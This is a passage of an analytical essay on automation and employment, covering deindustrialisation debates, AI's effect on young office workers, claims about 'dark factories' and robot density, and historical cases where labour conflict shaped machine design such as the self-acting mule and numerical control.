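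The best reply is that Benanav's equation is true by definition, so it can't identify a cause. In the second period of the example, one could equally say that employment falls because output grows too slowly or because productivity grows too fast. Output and productivity are also connected through prices. Bessen estimates that by the late twentieth century American demand for cloth, steel and cars was so nearly satisfied that labour-saving machines cut jobs in those industries even without faster productivity growth. Benanav could answer that billions of people still own few manufactured goods and can't afford more, so demand is limited by low incomes rather than satisfied wants.

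Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. Benanav explains why factory employment stopped growing and began to shrink, and he argues persuasively that a surge of automation was not the reason. His critics explain why slow growth leads to job losses at all, which it would not do if each worker produced the same amount every year. Benanav's point matters more for assessing the claim that machines are now replacing labour in a new way, at least for the years before generative AI.

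### China and poorer countries

China is a harder case for Benanav because its output kept growing fast. The country's statistics office reports that employment in manufacturing, mining and construction, which it counts together, fell from about 232 million in 2012 to about 215 million in 2023, or 0.7 per cent a year. Output grew by roughly 5 or 6 per cent a year, so productivity must have grown faster. Benanav could point out that output had grown at nearly twice that rate before 2012. The employment figures are also an imperfect guide to factories because they include construction workers, who suffered from the property slump of the early 2020s.

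Individual examples from China are more dramatic. Giuntella and colleagues report that Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, replaced more than 400,000 jobs with robots between 2012 and 2016, and that Zhejiang province replaced two million workers in about two years. These figures count jobs removed but don't show how many people found work elsewhere.

The economist Dani Rodrik, in *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), showed that many poorer countries were losing industry before they had built much of it. Manufacturing's share of employment usually rises as a country develops and then falls. In countries such as Britain and Sweden, it peaked at incomes of about $14,000 per person, in 1990 dollars. In India and many African countries, it seems to have peaked at around $700. Rodrik blamed both trade and labour-saving technology. When technology elsewhere makes manufactured goods cheaper, a country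 that imports them loses some of its own manufacturing even if it uses no robots. Asian exporters mostly avoided this early decline, while Latin America did badly.

This is a problem for Silver's argument that investment keeps creating powerful new workforces, because it implies there will be fewer places where car plants or textile mills hire as many workers as they used to. But robots don't always reduce employment in poorer countries. Arias, César and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy*, found that robots raised employment and wages in Viet Nam between 2014 and 2020. *Automation and Manufacturing Performance in a Developing Country*, a World Bank paper on Indonesia between 2008 and 2015, reports more local jobs in factories and services as plants with robots became more involved in international supply chains. Perhaps these countries are like the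 French firms that adopted robots, and some of their new jobs came at the expense of competitors abroad, but studies of one country at a time can't show whether this happened.

### AI and young office workers

Generative AI, which produces text, code and images, is used for work that robots never did. The most closely watched evidence on its effects comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used these records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Software development and customer service were among the most exposed. The paper found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other young workers, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady.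 The decline was concentrated where AI does the work itself, and less evident where it helps people do it. Pay changed much less than employment.

Their August 2026 revision, which extends the data to June 2026, still found no widespread displacement across the economy, but the gap for young workers had grown to 19 per cent. That figure compares employment in more and less exposed occupations, so it isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs to AI. If employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19 per cent gap would put the more exposed ones at about 89.

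*年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the comparable figure for July 2025 at 15 per cent and attributes the gap to reduced hiring, not dismissals. It also lists the revision's caveats. The gap narrows after adjusting for education, and part of it opened before generative AI was widely used. It is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys, and more sensitive to the choice of model after adjusting for each firm's overall hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the result as a pattern in the data and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

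Higher interest rates are a rival explanation, since they arrived at about the same time as ChatGPT and could have hurt employers such as software companies. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level jobs in exposed occupations fared worse. Their 2025 result also held when they excluded technology firms. Interest rates are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the earlier start of the divergence suggests that AI doesn't either.

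Other evidence suggests smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and found almost no change in hours or earnings up to 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than today's. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a summer 2026 survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6 per cent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion.

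Three per cent of that sample is fewer than forty people, and workers don't always know why they lost a job. The survey is also compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate whom nobody hired has no lost job to report, and an older worker may well have received a promotion.

Reduced hiring takes a long time to affect total employment. In an occupation of 1,000 people with forty-year careers, 25 would retire every year. If employers stopped hiring, the occupation would shrink by only 10 per cent in four years, and if they halved their hiring, by 5 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the lack of economy-wide displacement by June 2026 whether exposed occupations are stable or slowly shrinking. German school-leavers who found fewer openings in factories could go to university or into services. Those routes may help young people less now, because they used to lead to many of the jobs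 most exposed to AI.

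## How close factories have come to running without people

Companies and journalists use the term "dark factory" for anything from a machining cell that runs overnight to a phone plant meant to run without people all year. A plant with no workers seems the clearest evidence that machines can replace labour, but a plant called a dark factory may run without people only part of the time.

### From one machine to a whole plant

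A single machine, a shift, a line or an entire plant can run unattended, and each leaves different work for people:

| What runs unattended | Loading and supply | Inspection | Repair | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | An operator clamps in each part or batch | The operator measures the parts afterwards | Staff nearby | Staff on site |
| One shift | A crew fills the pallets before going home | Gauges at night, people in the morning | Usually waits until morning | Staff on site |
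| One line | People or driverless vehicles bring parts from the stores | Cameras and gauges, with people checking doubtful cases | Technicians elsewhere in the plant | Engineers on site |
| A whole plant | Machines inside, suppliers and lorry drivers outside | Cameras and gauges | Visiting technicians | Engineers elsewhere |

Singh (2026) writes in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* that a machining cell making the same part for weeks can run unattended overnight with pallet changers, robot loaders, gauges that measure parts during production and sensors that track tool wear. Cells handle varied work poorly because unexpected differences require judgement. The equipment is also expensive, and although firms with steady demand can recover the cost, workshops with short production runs rarely can.

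Long chains of machines are harder to leave alone because their faults add up. If a machine needs a person at random times, once every 100 hours on average, its chance of getting through an eight-hour night without help is about 92 per cent (e^−0.08). A line of 50 such machines needs someone every two hours on average, and its chance of getting through the night is less than 2 per cent (e^−4). A workshop can therefore leave a single machine running overnight even if that machine is too unreliable for an unattended line.

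An unattended plant therefore has to predict and prevent most of its faults. Engineers hope to do this with "digital twins", computer models that use live data from the equipment to forecast wear and schedule repairs. But Singh reports that large installations are rare, and that many so-called twins only display sensor readings and can't act on the machines, so a person still has to monitor the display.

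### Why some earlier attempts worked and others failed

The Japanese robot maker FANUC opened its first fully automated line in 2001. According to New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year*, by 2003 FANUC had a factory near Mount Fuji where robots built about 50 other robots a day and ran unsupervised for up to a month. A FANUC vice-president said the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights.

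To have a 90 per cent chance of running for a month without help, a factory must need a person no more than about once every nine months. "Up to a month" probably describes FANUC's best runs, but even these require very reliable equipment. FANUC designed both the product and much of the machinery that made it, so its engineers could alter a part that was hard for a robot to handle. It also made only about 18,000 robots a year at that rate, from a fairly narrow range.

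Conditions were similar at a Philips plant in the Netherlands, where 128 robots made electric razors and nine people checked quality at the end of the line. Razors are small, rigid and much alike, and Philips sold enough of them to justify specialized equipment.

General Motors attempted much more complicated automation in the 1980s. Its chairman, Roger Smith, spent tens of billions of dollars on modernisation, and the company formed a joint venture with FANUC to make robots. At GM's new Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985, robots reportedly sprayed paint on one another and welded car doors shut. Robots of the 1980s mostly repeated their programmed movements whether or not the door was in the right place. GM did better in Fremont, California, where it ran a plant with Toyota using fairly ordinary machinery and many former GM workers. Toyota's managers made the process reliable before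 automating it, and they expected workers to stop the line when they saw a defect.

Tesla later bought the Fremont plant and repeated some of GM's mistakes. It planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, but made fewer than 2,500 in the whole last quarter. In April 2018, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that "humans are underrated". By his account, one robot had kept failing to pick up fluffy mats that went on top of the battery, and Tesla gave the job to people before discovering that the car didn't need the mats. Tesla also removed a complex network of conveyors, hired more people and set up another assembly line in a tent, and it reached 5,000 cars in a week at the end of June.

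Adidas had more success with its machines, but its automated factories made too few kinds of shoe and were too far from other suppliers. The two Speedfactories, in Ansbach, Germany, and near Atlanta, were supposed to make running shoes close to customers and change designs quickly. They employed about 160 people each, so they were never dark factories. Together they were designed to make about a million pairs a year, while Adidas sold more than 400 million. In November 2019 the company announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at suppliers in Asia, where it already made most of its shoes.

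These cases show that a company can't judge automation machine by machine. Musk's mat-laying robot was unnecessary, and the Speedfactories closed although they could make shoes. Car assembly and shoemaking may not always need people, though, because robots have become much better at seeing and handling things.

### Xiaomi's phone plant

The most famous dark factory today is in Changping, a district of Beijing, where the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi opened it in 2024. It can make ten million phones a year. Open Magazine's *Inside China's dark factories* (2026) repeats the popular claim that it makes a phone every second with nobody on the floor, but that rate would produce 31.5 million phones a year. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* notes that ten million a year is one about every 3.15 seconds. At full capacity, each of the plant's 11 lines therefore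 finishes a phone roughly every 35 seconds.

Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, made a more careful claim about the company's Changping factory than many reports did. In a video quoted by New Atlas, he said that "100% of the key processes are automated". This is compatible with SlashGear's figure of 81 per cent automation across the whole production line, as long as Xiaomi does not count the rest among its key processes. SlashGear adds that people still supervise and maintain the machines. New Atlas called the factory "100% automated", but also described people in gowns and caps in its control room. Lam (2025), in *No lights, no workers*, wrote that the plant runs without any human presence. Lam also cited a definition from the German company Siemens, under which Changping is not a dark factory because it needs staff on site.

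None of these accounts includes a headcount, and the 81 per cent figure isn't enough to work one out. It might be the share of production steps, machines or working time that is automated. A plant that automates 81 of its 100 production steps still has 19 per cent of the direct work left if every step used to take the same time, but half of it left if the other 19 steps used to take half of the workers' time.

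Xiaomi's factory cost 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million), or $33 for each phone it can make in a year. If the equipment lasts five years and always runs at full capacity, the investment comes to about $6.60 per phone, before interest and upkeep. At a quarter of capacity, it comes to about $26. Xiaomi can hope for large volumes because it designs the phones, wrote all the factory's software and built most of the packaging equipment. A smaller manufacturer that bought similar robots might never earn back the money.

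### A car plant and a machining plant

The carmaker Changan opened an even larger plant in Chongqing in 2024 and called it Asia's largest dark factory. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a dimly lit building where more than 2,000 robots and driverless vehicles help to turn out a car every 60 seconds. The study reports that Changan's costs are 20 per cent lower than with traditional methods, but it doesn't give the number of employees. That number can't be worked out from the saving, which may also come from less waste, fewer defects or cheaper energy.

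Their description of the plant is also more cautious than it first appears. They write that it can "theoretically" operate without human labour, and later that even highly automated Chinese factories still need some. This is to be expected in a car plant. Robots are good at welding the body, where the parts are rigid and the movements repeat. Fitting flexible cables, seats and trim to cars with different options is harder, and carmakers have generally kept many more people for that work.

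*「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026), a September report on the Japanese-language website of the *People's Daily*, describes a visit to Shenyang Machine Tool at ten o'clock at night. Hardly anyone was in sight. Driverless vehicles carried parts to a dozen or so large machining centres, where robot arms loaded them. A section head said that one person used to manage at most two machines, loading them by hand, and that the automated line was 50 per cent more productive. If that means output per worker, the same output now takes two-thirds as much labour as before, which is a large saving but far from a plant without workers.

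There are other signs that people still work in the plant. It uses AI to detect smoking in important areas, which suggests that people go there, and it has an automatic system for managing the lights. The report gives no headcount, but "hardly anyone at ten at night" probably describes an unattended shift rather than a plant that always runs without people.

Robots inspect and clean an ore-processing plant owned by the steel company Ansteel, while staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. The plant floor may well be empty, but the plant still depends on people to monitor it and make decisions. Moving staff off the floor protects them from dust and heavy machinery but doesn't necessarily reduce their number.

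The report also counts China's officially graded smart factories. More than 56,000 have reached the basic level, about 9,000 the advanced level, just over 500 the next level, and 15 the top "flagship" level. These grades measure the use of digital technology, not the absence of workers, so even the top 15 are not necessarily dark.

### The Gartner forecast

The consultancy Gartner is the usual source for claims that dark factories will soon be normal. According to Open Magazine, Gartner expected 60 per cent of manufacturers worldwide to adopt "some form of this model" by 2026. The article describes plants with no workers just before giving this figure, so readers could easily conclude that most factories would have none by that date.

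A narrower version of the forecast also circulates, in which 60 per cent of manufacturers would have more than two completely lights-out processes in at least one facility. Open Magazine doesn't cite a Gartner report, but the narrower version is probably closer to the original because its condition can be checked. A company with 40 fully staffed plants would meet it by running three processes, such as machining, washing and packing, unattended in one plant. The forecast could therefore come true without any dark factories in Siemens's sense.

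### Counting robots

Robot installations give a better idea of how fast automation is spreading, though they don't measure how many plants run without people. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. The number in use rose by 9 per cent to 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. The Federation expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

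China installed 354,000 of the robots, or 59 per cent, and the United States about 38,500. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) lists China's main buyers as the electronics industry (96,400), the car industry (78,900), and the metal and machinery industry (78,700).

Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, allows comparison between countries of different sizes. In November 2026 the International Federation of Robotics (2026) published these figures for 2025, which Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) reports in more detail. The last column is simply 10,000 divided by the density:

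| Country | Robots per 10,000 employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
| Singapore | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |
| World | 152 | 66 |

Even South Korea has nine factory employees for every robot. A national average could include a few dark factories, but factories in general are nowhere near running without people. However, the figures understate automation in industries such as textiles and chemicals, because the International Federation of Robotics counts only robots.

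#### Why China's figures disagree

The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* ranked China third in the world for 2023, with 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The Federation now gives a figure of 193 for 2025, even though China has installed hundreds of thousands of robots since 2023, because it changed its count of workers.

In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, Michael calculated how many workers the old figure of 470 robots per 10,000 workers assumed. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so that density implied only 37 million manufacturing workers. This was close to the official figure for "urban non-private units", a category that dates from the planned economy and leaves out private companies. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1000 employees* lists the China Statistical Yearbook,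 where that figure appears, among the Federation's sources. China's 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people. With 105 million workers, the density was 167.

The International Federation of Robotics has since revised its method. Its *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives China 166 robots per 10,000 workers for 2024, based on new data from China's statistics office. This figure is close to Michael's result partly by coincidence, because the two are for different years. China had about 2 million robots in 2024, so a density of 166 implies roughly 120 million workers. The Federation therefore seems to count most of the self-employed too.

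The choice reverses the comparison with the United States. By the Federation's current method, American factories have more robots per worker than Chinese ones. Grant-Chapman and colleagues use the new Chinese figure of 166 in one part of their study, but elsewhere they compare the old figure of 470 with an American density of 295 and call for the United States to close the gap. China does have more robots in total, and its density is growing faster, having risen by 147 per cent since 2020.

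Robot densities for other countries also need careful reading. South Korea's fell from 1,220 in 2024 to 1,066 in 2025, even though its factories installed 30,000 robots that year. Revised data are a more plausible explanation for the drop than factories scrapping an eighth of their robots.

### What general-purpose robots can do

Most industrial robots do one job in a carefully arranged space. A general-purpose robot would take over the varied jobs that still need people, without the company rebuilding the line. Many developers have chosen a human shape for these robots so that they can use the same shelves, doors and tools as people.

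In February 2026, Grant-Chapman and colleagues thought humanoid robots from the leading Chinese makers were years away from true autonomy. They noted that people were controlling many of the robots in demonstrations remotely, either openly or secretly. Manufacturers sold about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with 600,000 industrial robots.

Nine months later, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a Google DeepMind vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into robot movements. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid built by the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. One model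 tracked the overall job while another moved the arms and hands. The robot worked autonomously and succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

This is real progress, because factories usually give such picking jobs to people. But DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, so the 96 per cent success rate could come from 24 out of 25 attempts or 2,400 out of 2,500. It also did not disclose how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran.

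What a 96 per cent success rate means also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the rate applies to whole containers, a line that makes a car every minute and needs one container per car will have a failure every 25 minutes on average. If it applies to single brackets and a container needs ten of them, only about two-thirds of the containers will be right first time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). A mistake may take only a few seconds to correct if the robot notices it and tries again, but otherwise the wrong part goes to the line.

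Robots' performance still varies greatly from job to job. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Google's new robot model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts, up from 0 for the previous model. It took down a hanging mug and set it on a table in 75 per cent, up from 29, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent, up from 0. Such improvement in one generation makes it risky to assume that any of these jobs will need people for long. But to run a plant without people, robots must do every job reliably at the same time, including the ones they are worst at.

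### The last 5 per cent

Suppose machines run 19 of a production line's 20 stations, and a person connects a cable at the other. By number of stations, the line is 95 per cent automated. But if nobody connects the cable, all output stops once the space before that station fills up and the stations after it run out of work. With room for 60 products on each side, a line that makes one a minute can keep running for up to an hour.

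A company may have good reasons for leaving the last job to people. If that job is connecting a cable and it takes four workers across all shifts, at $50,000 a year each, it costs $200,000 a year. A $2 million robot cell would take ten years to pay for itself, and the product will probably change before then. Companies first automate the jobs that are easiest to automate and most expensive to staff, so each further step tends to save less and cost more.

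This bottleneck keeps the line from running without people, but it saves very few jobs. If the line once had 400 workers and now has four, 99 per cent of the jobs are gone. The remaining four workers may gain some bargaining power, but they could also lose their jobs suddenly, because the company needs only one good solution. It doesn't have to be a robot. Engineers can redesign the product to eliminate the cable, as Tesla did with the mats, or the company can buy a part with the cable already attached.

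Restrepo assumes an automated economy in which machines can do all the work that growth depends on. In the factories at Changping, Chongqing and Shenyang, machines cannot yet do all the work, even though conditions there are unusually good for automation. But a factory that still needs some people can still support the weaker claim that employers need far fewer workers to make the same goods.

### Where the work goes

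A part with the cable already attached still needs someone, or some machine, to attach it. Some of the labour that leaves a dark factory moves to its suppliers, and some moves to the people who build, maintain and program the plant. To find out how much labour automation saves, one has to add these together:

*L* = *d* + *s* + *E*/*N*

Here *L* is the labour in each phone, *d* is the work done in the factory (including maintenance), and *s* is the suppliers' work. *E* is the work of building, equipping and programming the plant, spread over the *N* phones it makes in its lifetime.

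Suppose an ordinary plant uses 20 minutes of its own labour per phone and its suppliers use another 100. Building and equipping the plant took 2 million hours of labour, or 6 minutes per phone if it makes 20 million phones. A highly automated plant with the same output and supplier labour uses only 4 minutes of its own labour per phone, but takes 5 million hours to build, equip and program, or 15 minutes per phone. The plant's own labour falls by 80 per cent, but total labour per phone falls from 126 minutes to 119, or by less than 6 per cent.

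These invented numbers illustrate how a nearly empty assembly plant can exist in an industry that employs many people. Phone assemblers buy most of their screens, cameras and chips from other companies. A carmaker that buys finished seats instead of making them has fewer employees per car without automating anything. Headcounts for a single plant, even where companies publish them, can therefore exaggerate how much labour machines have replaced.

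Automation does not only move labour elsewhere. Companies may automate for precision or speed, but a plant built to cut labour costs has to reduce total hours or shift the work to lower-paid people, because the owner would save nothing on labour if the same hours reappeared elsewhere at the same pay. Construction work also ends when the plant opens, whereas an assembly job might have lasted for decades.

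Maintenance and programming jobs last longer than assembly jobs, but there are fewer of them, they require different skills, and they may be at other companies or in other cities. The Federation expects easier programming and simpler installation to make robots cheaper to introduce, which means fewer hours of skilled work for each robot. Nearly 100 welding robots from the Chinese supplier Siasun began operating at one of the carmaker Geely's plants in spring 2026, but the work of making such robots is no safer from automation than the work they take over. Robots were already making robots at FANUC's plant near Mount Fuji in 2003.

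## Whether labour conflict shapes the machines

An employer may be willing to spend more than a worker's wages to replace someone who can stop a whole production line. Marx thought that most inventions after 1825 resulted from conflict between workers and employers. If he was right, such conflict helps determine which machines exist, so technology is not an independent driver of history.

Labour conflict can make people look for a machine sooner, or it can affect which of two workable designs is chosen. The second effect is the bigger problem for technological determinism, because it means the same technical knowledge could have produced a different kind of factory.

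### The self-acting mule

A spinning mule turns loose cotton into yarn on a long row of spindles, which stand on a moving carriage. According to the Linda Hall Library, the carriage on the self-acting version could be more than 100 feet long. It moves back about five feet, drawing out the cotton, then returns while the yarn winds on to the spindles. On earlier mules, a spinner had to push the carriage back and keep the yarn at an even tension, which took skill. Spinners were the best-paid workers in the mill, and when they went on strike, everyone else had to stop too.

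In *Richard Roberts by Samuel Smiles*, the Victorian biographer writes that during a long strike in 1824, some mill owners asked the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts for a spinning mule that would run by itself. Roberts said he knew nothing about cotton spinning, and the owners had to call three times before he took the job. Four months later he had a machine, which he patented in 1825. According to a newspaper report reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Richard Roberts*, it kept the tension the same whether a spindle was empty or full. Smiles wrote that it needed only a few boys and girls to watch it and mend broken threads.

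The economic historian Kristine Bruland argued in 1982 that strikes led to inventions such as this one. *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023) gives two more examples. A wool workers' strike in 1833 led to a wool-combing machine, and a boilermakers' strike in 1837 led the engineer William Fairbairn to develop a riveting machine. Fairbairn wrote that he "determined to do without" the strikers.

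Mill owners could already spin without skilled men by using the throstle, a continuous spinning frame tended by women. But British firms preferred the mule from 1780 to 1860, according to *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, which draws on the records of fourteen firms. The owners who went to Roberts wanted to keep the mule without depending on the men who ran it.

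However, the strike explains less than Smiles's story suggests. It explains why Roberts began work when he did, but technical difficulties determined when he succeeded. Other inventors had built self-acting mules before 1824, but none came into practical use, and Roberts's 1825 machine also failed. His firm spent £12,000 on development before he patented an improved version in 1830, far too late to defeat the strikers of 1824. By 1839 the firm had recovered only £7,000 in profits.

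Aurich and Dittmar also tested whether strikes and inventions were correlated more generally. They collected more than 500 strike reports published in *The Times* between 1790 and 1849 and compared them with patents in the same industries. Each additional report was associated with 1.2 per cent more patents in that industry, or 2.3 per cent more in textiles. They estimate that the link in textiles strengthened by 7.6 percentage points after Parliament legalised unions in 1824. In a year with 50 textile patents, that increase amounts to about four more patents for each strike report.

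The relationship held when they allowed for each industry's wages and output, so it probably doesn't just reflect prosperous years in which both strikes and inventions were common. It also held among the better patents, but not among the top 5 per cent. There may have been too few of these to show an effect, or strikes may have encouraged useful improvements more than major breakthroughs.

The self-acting mule also did not give employers everything they wanted. Aurich and Dittmar found that it brought lower-paid jobs and reduced the pay of men who used the older mules, but skilled men remained in spinning. In a 1979 study of the machine, William Lazonick attributed their continued presence to how British mills organised the work. The spinner, now called a minder, supervised the piecers, the assistants who mended broken threads. This spared employers from supervising the piecers themselves,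 and strong unions defended the arrangement. The minder therefore kept his authority over other workers even though the machine had made his old skill less important.

### Steam against water

In *Fossil Capital* (2016), Andreas Malm argued that conflict also explains why British cotton mills switched from water to steam. A water wheel needs a suitable river and can run only when the flow allows, whereas owners could put a steam engine almost anywhere, as Marx noted. Owners of remote water mills had to attract workers and often house them, while owners in towns could hire from a large local population. As Pasquinelli summarises the argument, steam also let owners impose a working day governed by the clock.

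The alternative to steam was to keep developing water power. Reservoirs could have made a river's flow more regular, but the mill owners along it would have had to plan them together and share the cost. The philosopher Søren Mau, whom Pasquinelli quotes, concludes that steam won because water power was incompatible with competition between firms and with conflict between owners and workers, "not because it was cheaper or more productive".

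That conclusion depends on which costs one counts. Suppose a water mill spends £1,000 a year on power and £10,000 on labour, while a steam mill of the same size spends £2,000 on power and £8,500 on labour. Steam power costs twice as much, but the steam mill is £500 cheaper to run. Evidence that water power cost less therefore doesn't show that owners gave up money to gain control over workers, because that control may have saved them money.

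Economic historians have usually put more weight on the limits of water power and on improvements in the engine. The best sites were already in use, rivers ran low in dry weather, and better engines burned less coal for the same work. If so, someone planning a new mill had to compare an engine with the next available site, not with the cost of running an existing water wheel. But Malm thought plenty of water power remained undeveloped. Settling the matter would require the full cost of new steam and water mills in the same district, including housing and reservoirs.

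Even if Malm is right, his argument only explains why mill owners chose an existing technology. Inventors did not develop the steam engine to control cotton workers, but mill owners came to value it because they could install it in towns, where so many people depended on wages. A determinist can reply that without the engine, owners couldn't have used that labour in the same way.

### Ford's automation

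In May 1949, workers at Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit struck over the speed of the line. Ford later automated much of its engine production, including at a new plant near Cleveland. The new equipment moved engine blocks from one machine to the next automatically, so the machines set more of the pace. Ford could have kept separate machines and had people load them, but those workers would have been able to slow production down.

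Ford set up its automation department in 1947, so the 1949 strike can't have started the programme, even though the sequence of events seems to fit the idea that employers automate in response to strikes. The strike may have affected where and how quickly Ford automated, and earlier conflicts may have influenced the decision to start the programme.

Once Ford had automated, its competitors had a reason to follow even if their own workers cooperated. The rapid automation that Boggs saw at Chrysler after 1955 could have been a response to Ford's lower costs, to Chrysler's strikes, or to both.

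### Numerical control and record-playback

Machine tools, which cut metal into shape, allow a better test because engineers developed two ways of automating them at about the same time. Noble (2011) describes both in *Forces of Production*, a history first published in 1984. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then replayed the tape to make more parts. With numerical control, a programmer worked out every movement in advance from a drawing of the part and put the instructions on a tape.

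Noble compares record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance, and numerical control to a Jacquard loom, which weaves a pattern from punched cards. Record-playback needed a machinist to make a new recording whenever the part changed. Numerical control let employers move the programming to an office.

In 1946, a strike closed every General Electric (GE) plant in the country, and machinists were among the union's leaders. The next year, GE engineers in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated a record-playback system that could reproduce movements to within a thousandth of an inch. Earl Troup, who worked on GE's industrial applications, later told Noble that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". He thought management should control the machine, including its speed and output. Another engineer recalled that managers liked numerical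 control because they could write down what they wanted without having to argue.

These recollections are good evidence of what some managers wanted, since the men had no obvious reason to invent such motives. But record-playback's supporters also meant to save labour. One GE manager called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", because lower-paid operators could use the tapes these machinists made. The engineers didn't tell the union about the project. Machinists would have kept more control under record-playback, but employers would probably have needed fewer of them.

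#### Could record-playback have done the job?

The main technical objection to record-playback was that it could reproduce only what a machinist could do. In 1951 Lockheed wanted a machine that could shape aircraft skins by moving in five ways at once, faster than an operator could control it. With numerical control, a programmer could specify movements that no machinist had made. Record-playback also risked adding errors during both recording and playback.

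Noble replies that machinists could already do more than 90 per cent of metalworking jobs. Engineers could also remove pauses and mistakes from a recording, and they hoped to play it back faster. Even the Lockheed job is not a clear case against record-playback, because the toolmaker Giddings and Lewis won the contract by proposing that method, with a template to guide the machine during the recording. The company later switched to tapes made by computer.

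This is a strong reply to the claim that numerical control was the only practical choice for most factories, but it is a weaker explanation of why numerical control was adopted, because labour conflict was only one of several causes. GE's system was unfinished and had about 200 electronic tubes, which worried manufacturers. GE also tried to sell it to companies that built machine tools rather than to the workshops that might have used it.

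The United States Air Force probably mattered more than labour conflict. Thomas Edwards, its first monitor of the numerical control project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that recording a machinist's movements would be simpler and cheaper than the MIT system, which needed about 15,000 commands a minute. But the Air Force had already invested heavily in MIT's digital computers, and its senior officers stayed with numerical control. The journalist James Fallows wrote in a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books that the early machines were so expensive that companies used them only with an Air Force subsidy.

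Unions had some opportunity to influence the technology by supporting other designs, though they had far less money than the Air Force. Upadhya describes the Specialmatic, a system that the engineer F. P. Caruthers designed so that machinists could program it themselves with plugboards, keys and dials. Caruthers approached the United Auto Workers, but the union didn't take up the idea. It had also failed to act in 1949, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned its president about automation and offered to help.

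#### What happened on the shop floor

Numerical control did not always take programming away from machinists. In the same exchange, B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the field, wrote that he had never seen a successful change to numerical control without an experienced machinist in charge. He thought the method suited small workshops making batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Kuttner claimed that 90 per cent of the machines were in such workshops, but Fallows doubted this and cited a 1983 survey that found 60 per cent of them in plants with more than 100 employees. Even so, Kuttner's experience suggests that numerical control made it easier to separate programming from machining but did not require it.

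Recording a worker's movements remained the usual way to program robots for decades, which is hard to explain if employers simply disliked the method. Recording may have lasted because a robot often repeated the same job for a long time, so the worker who taught it gained little lasting power. A workshop that often changed its parts, by contrast, would have kept needing machinists to make recordings. This explanation fits Noble's account, but recording may also have suited robots better for technical reasons.

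### Do machines copy the organisation of work?

Pasquinelli argues that workers shape machines even without a strike. He builds on Charles Babbage, the British computing pioneer, who in 1832 anticipated Marx's point about dividing a craft into simple motions. Once each operation has its own tool, an inventor can connect the tools to a single source of power and make a machine. Employers can also see from the division of labour what each operation costs, and so what they could save by automating it.

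Babbage followed this method in his own work. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had divided the calculation of mathematical tables among many people, and Babbage designed his Difference Engine to carry out the same procedure mechanically. Pasquinelli thinks today's AI takes this further, because it learns from records of how people work and communicate, and so can imitate how they divide up tasks.

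Pasquinelli's theory explains some machines well. The envelope machine combined four operations that employers had already divided among four men. Numerical control also fits, because managers had long wanted to separate planning from manual work. But record-playback copied the work even more directly, and it lost out to numerical control. The theory can explain where both designs came from, but explaining the choice between them requires workers' resistance, employers' interests or the demands of the Air Force.

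A machine can also do things that nobody did before. When an aircraft part needs movements that no machinist can make, a programmer can't copy them from existing work. The organisation of labour is therefore an important source of designs, but it doesn't limit what engineers can invent.

### How much independence technology has left

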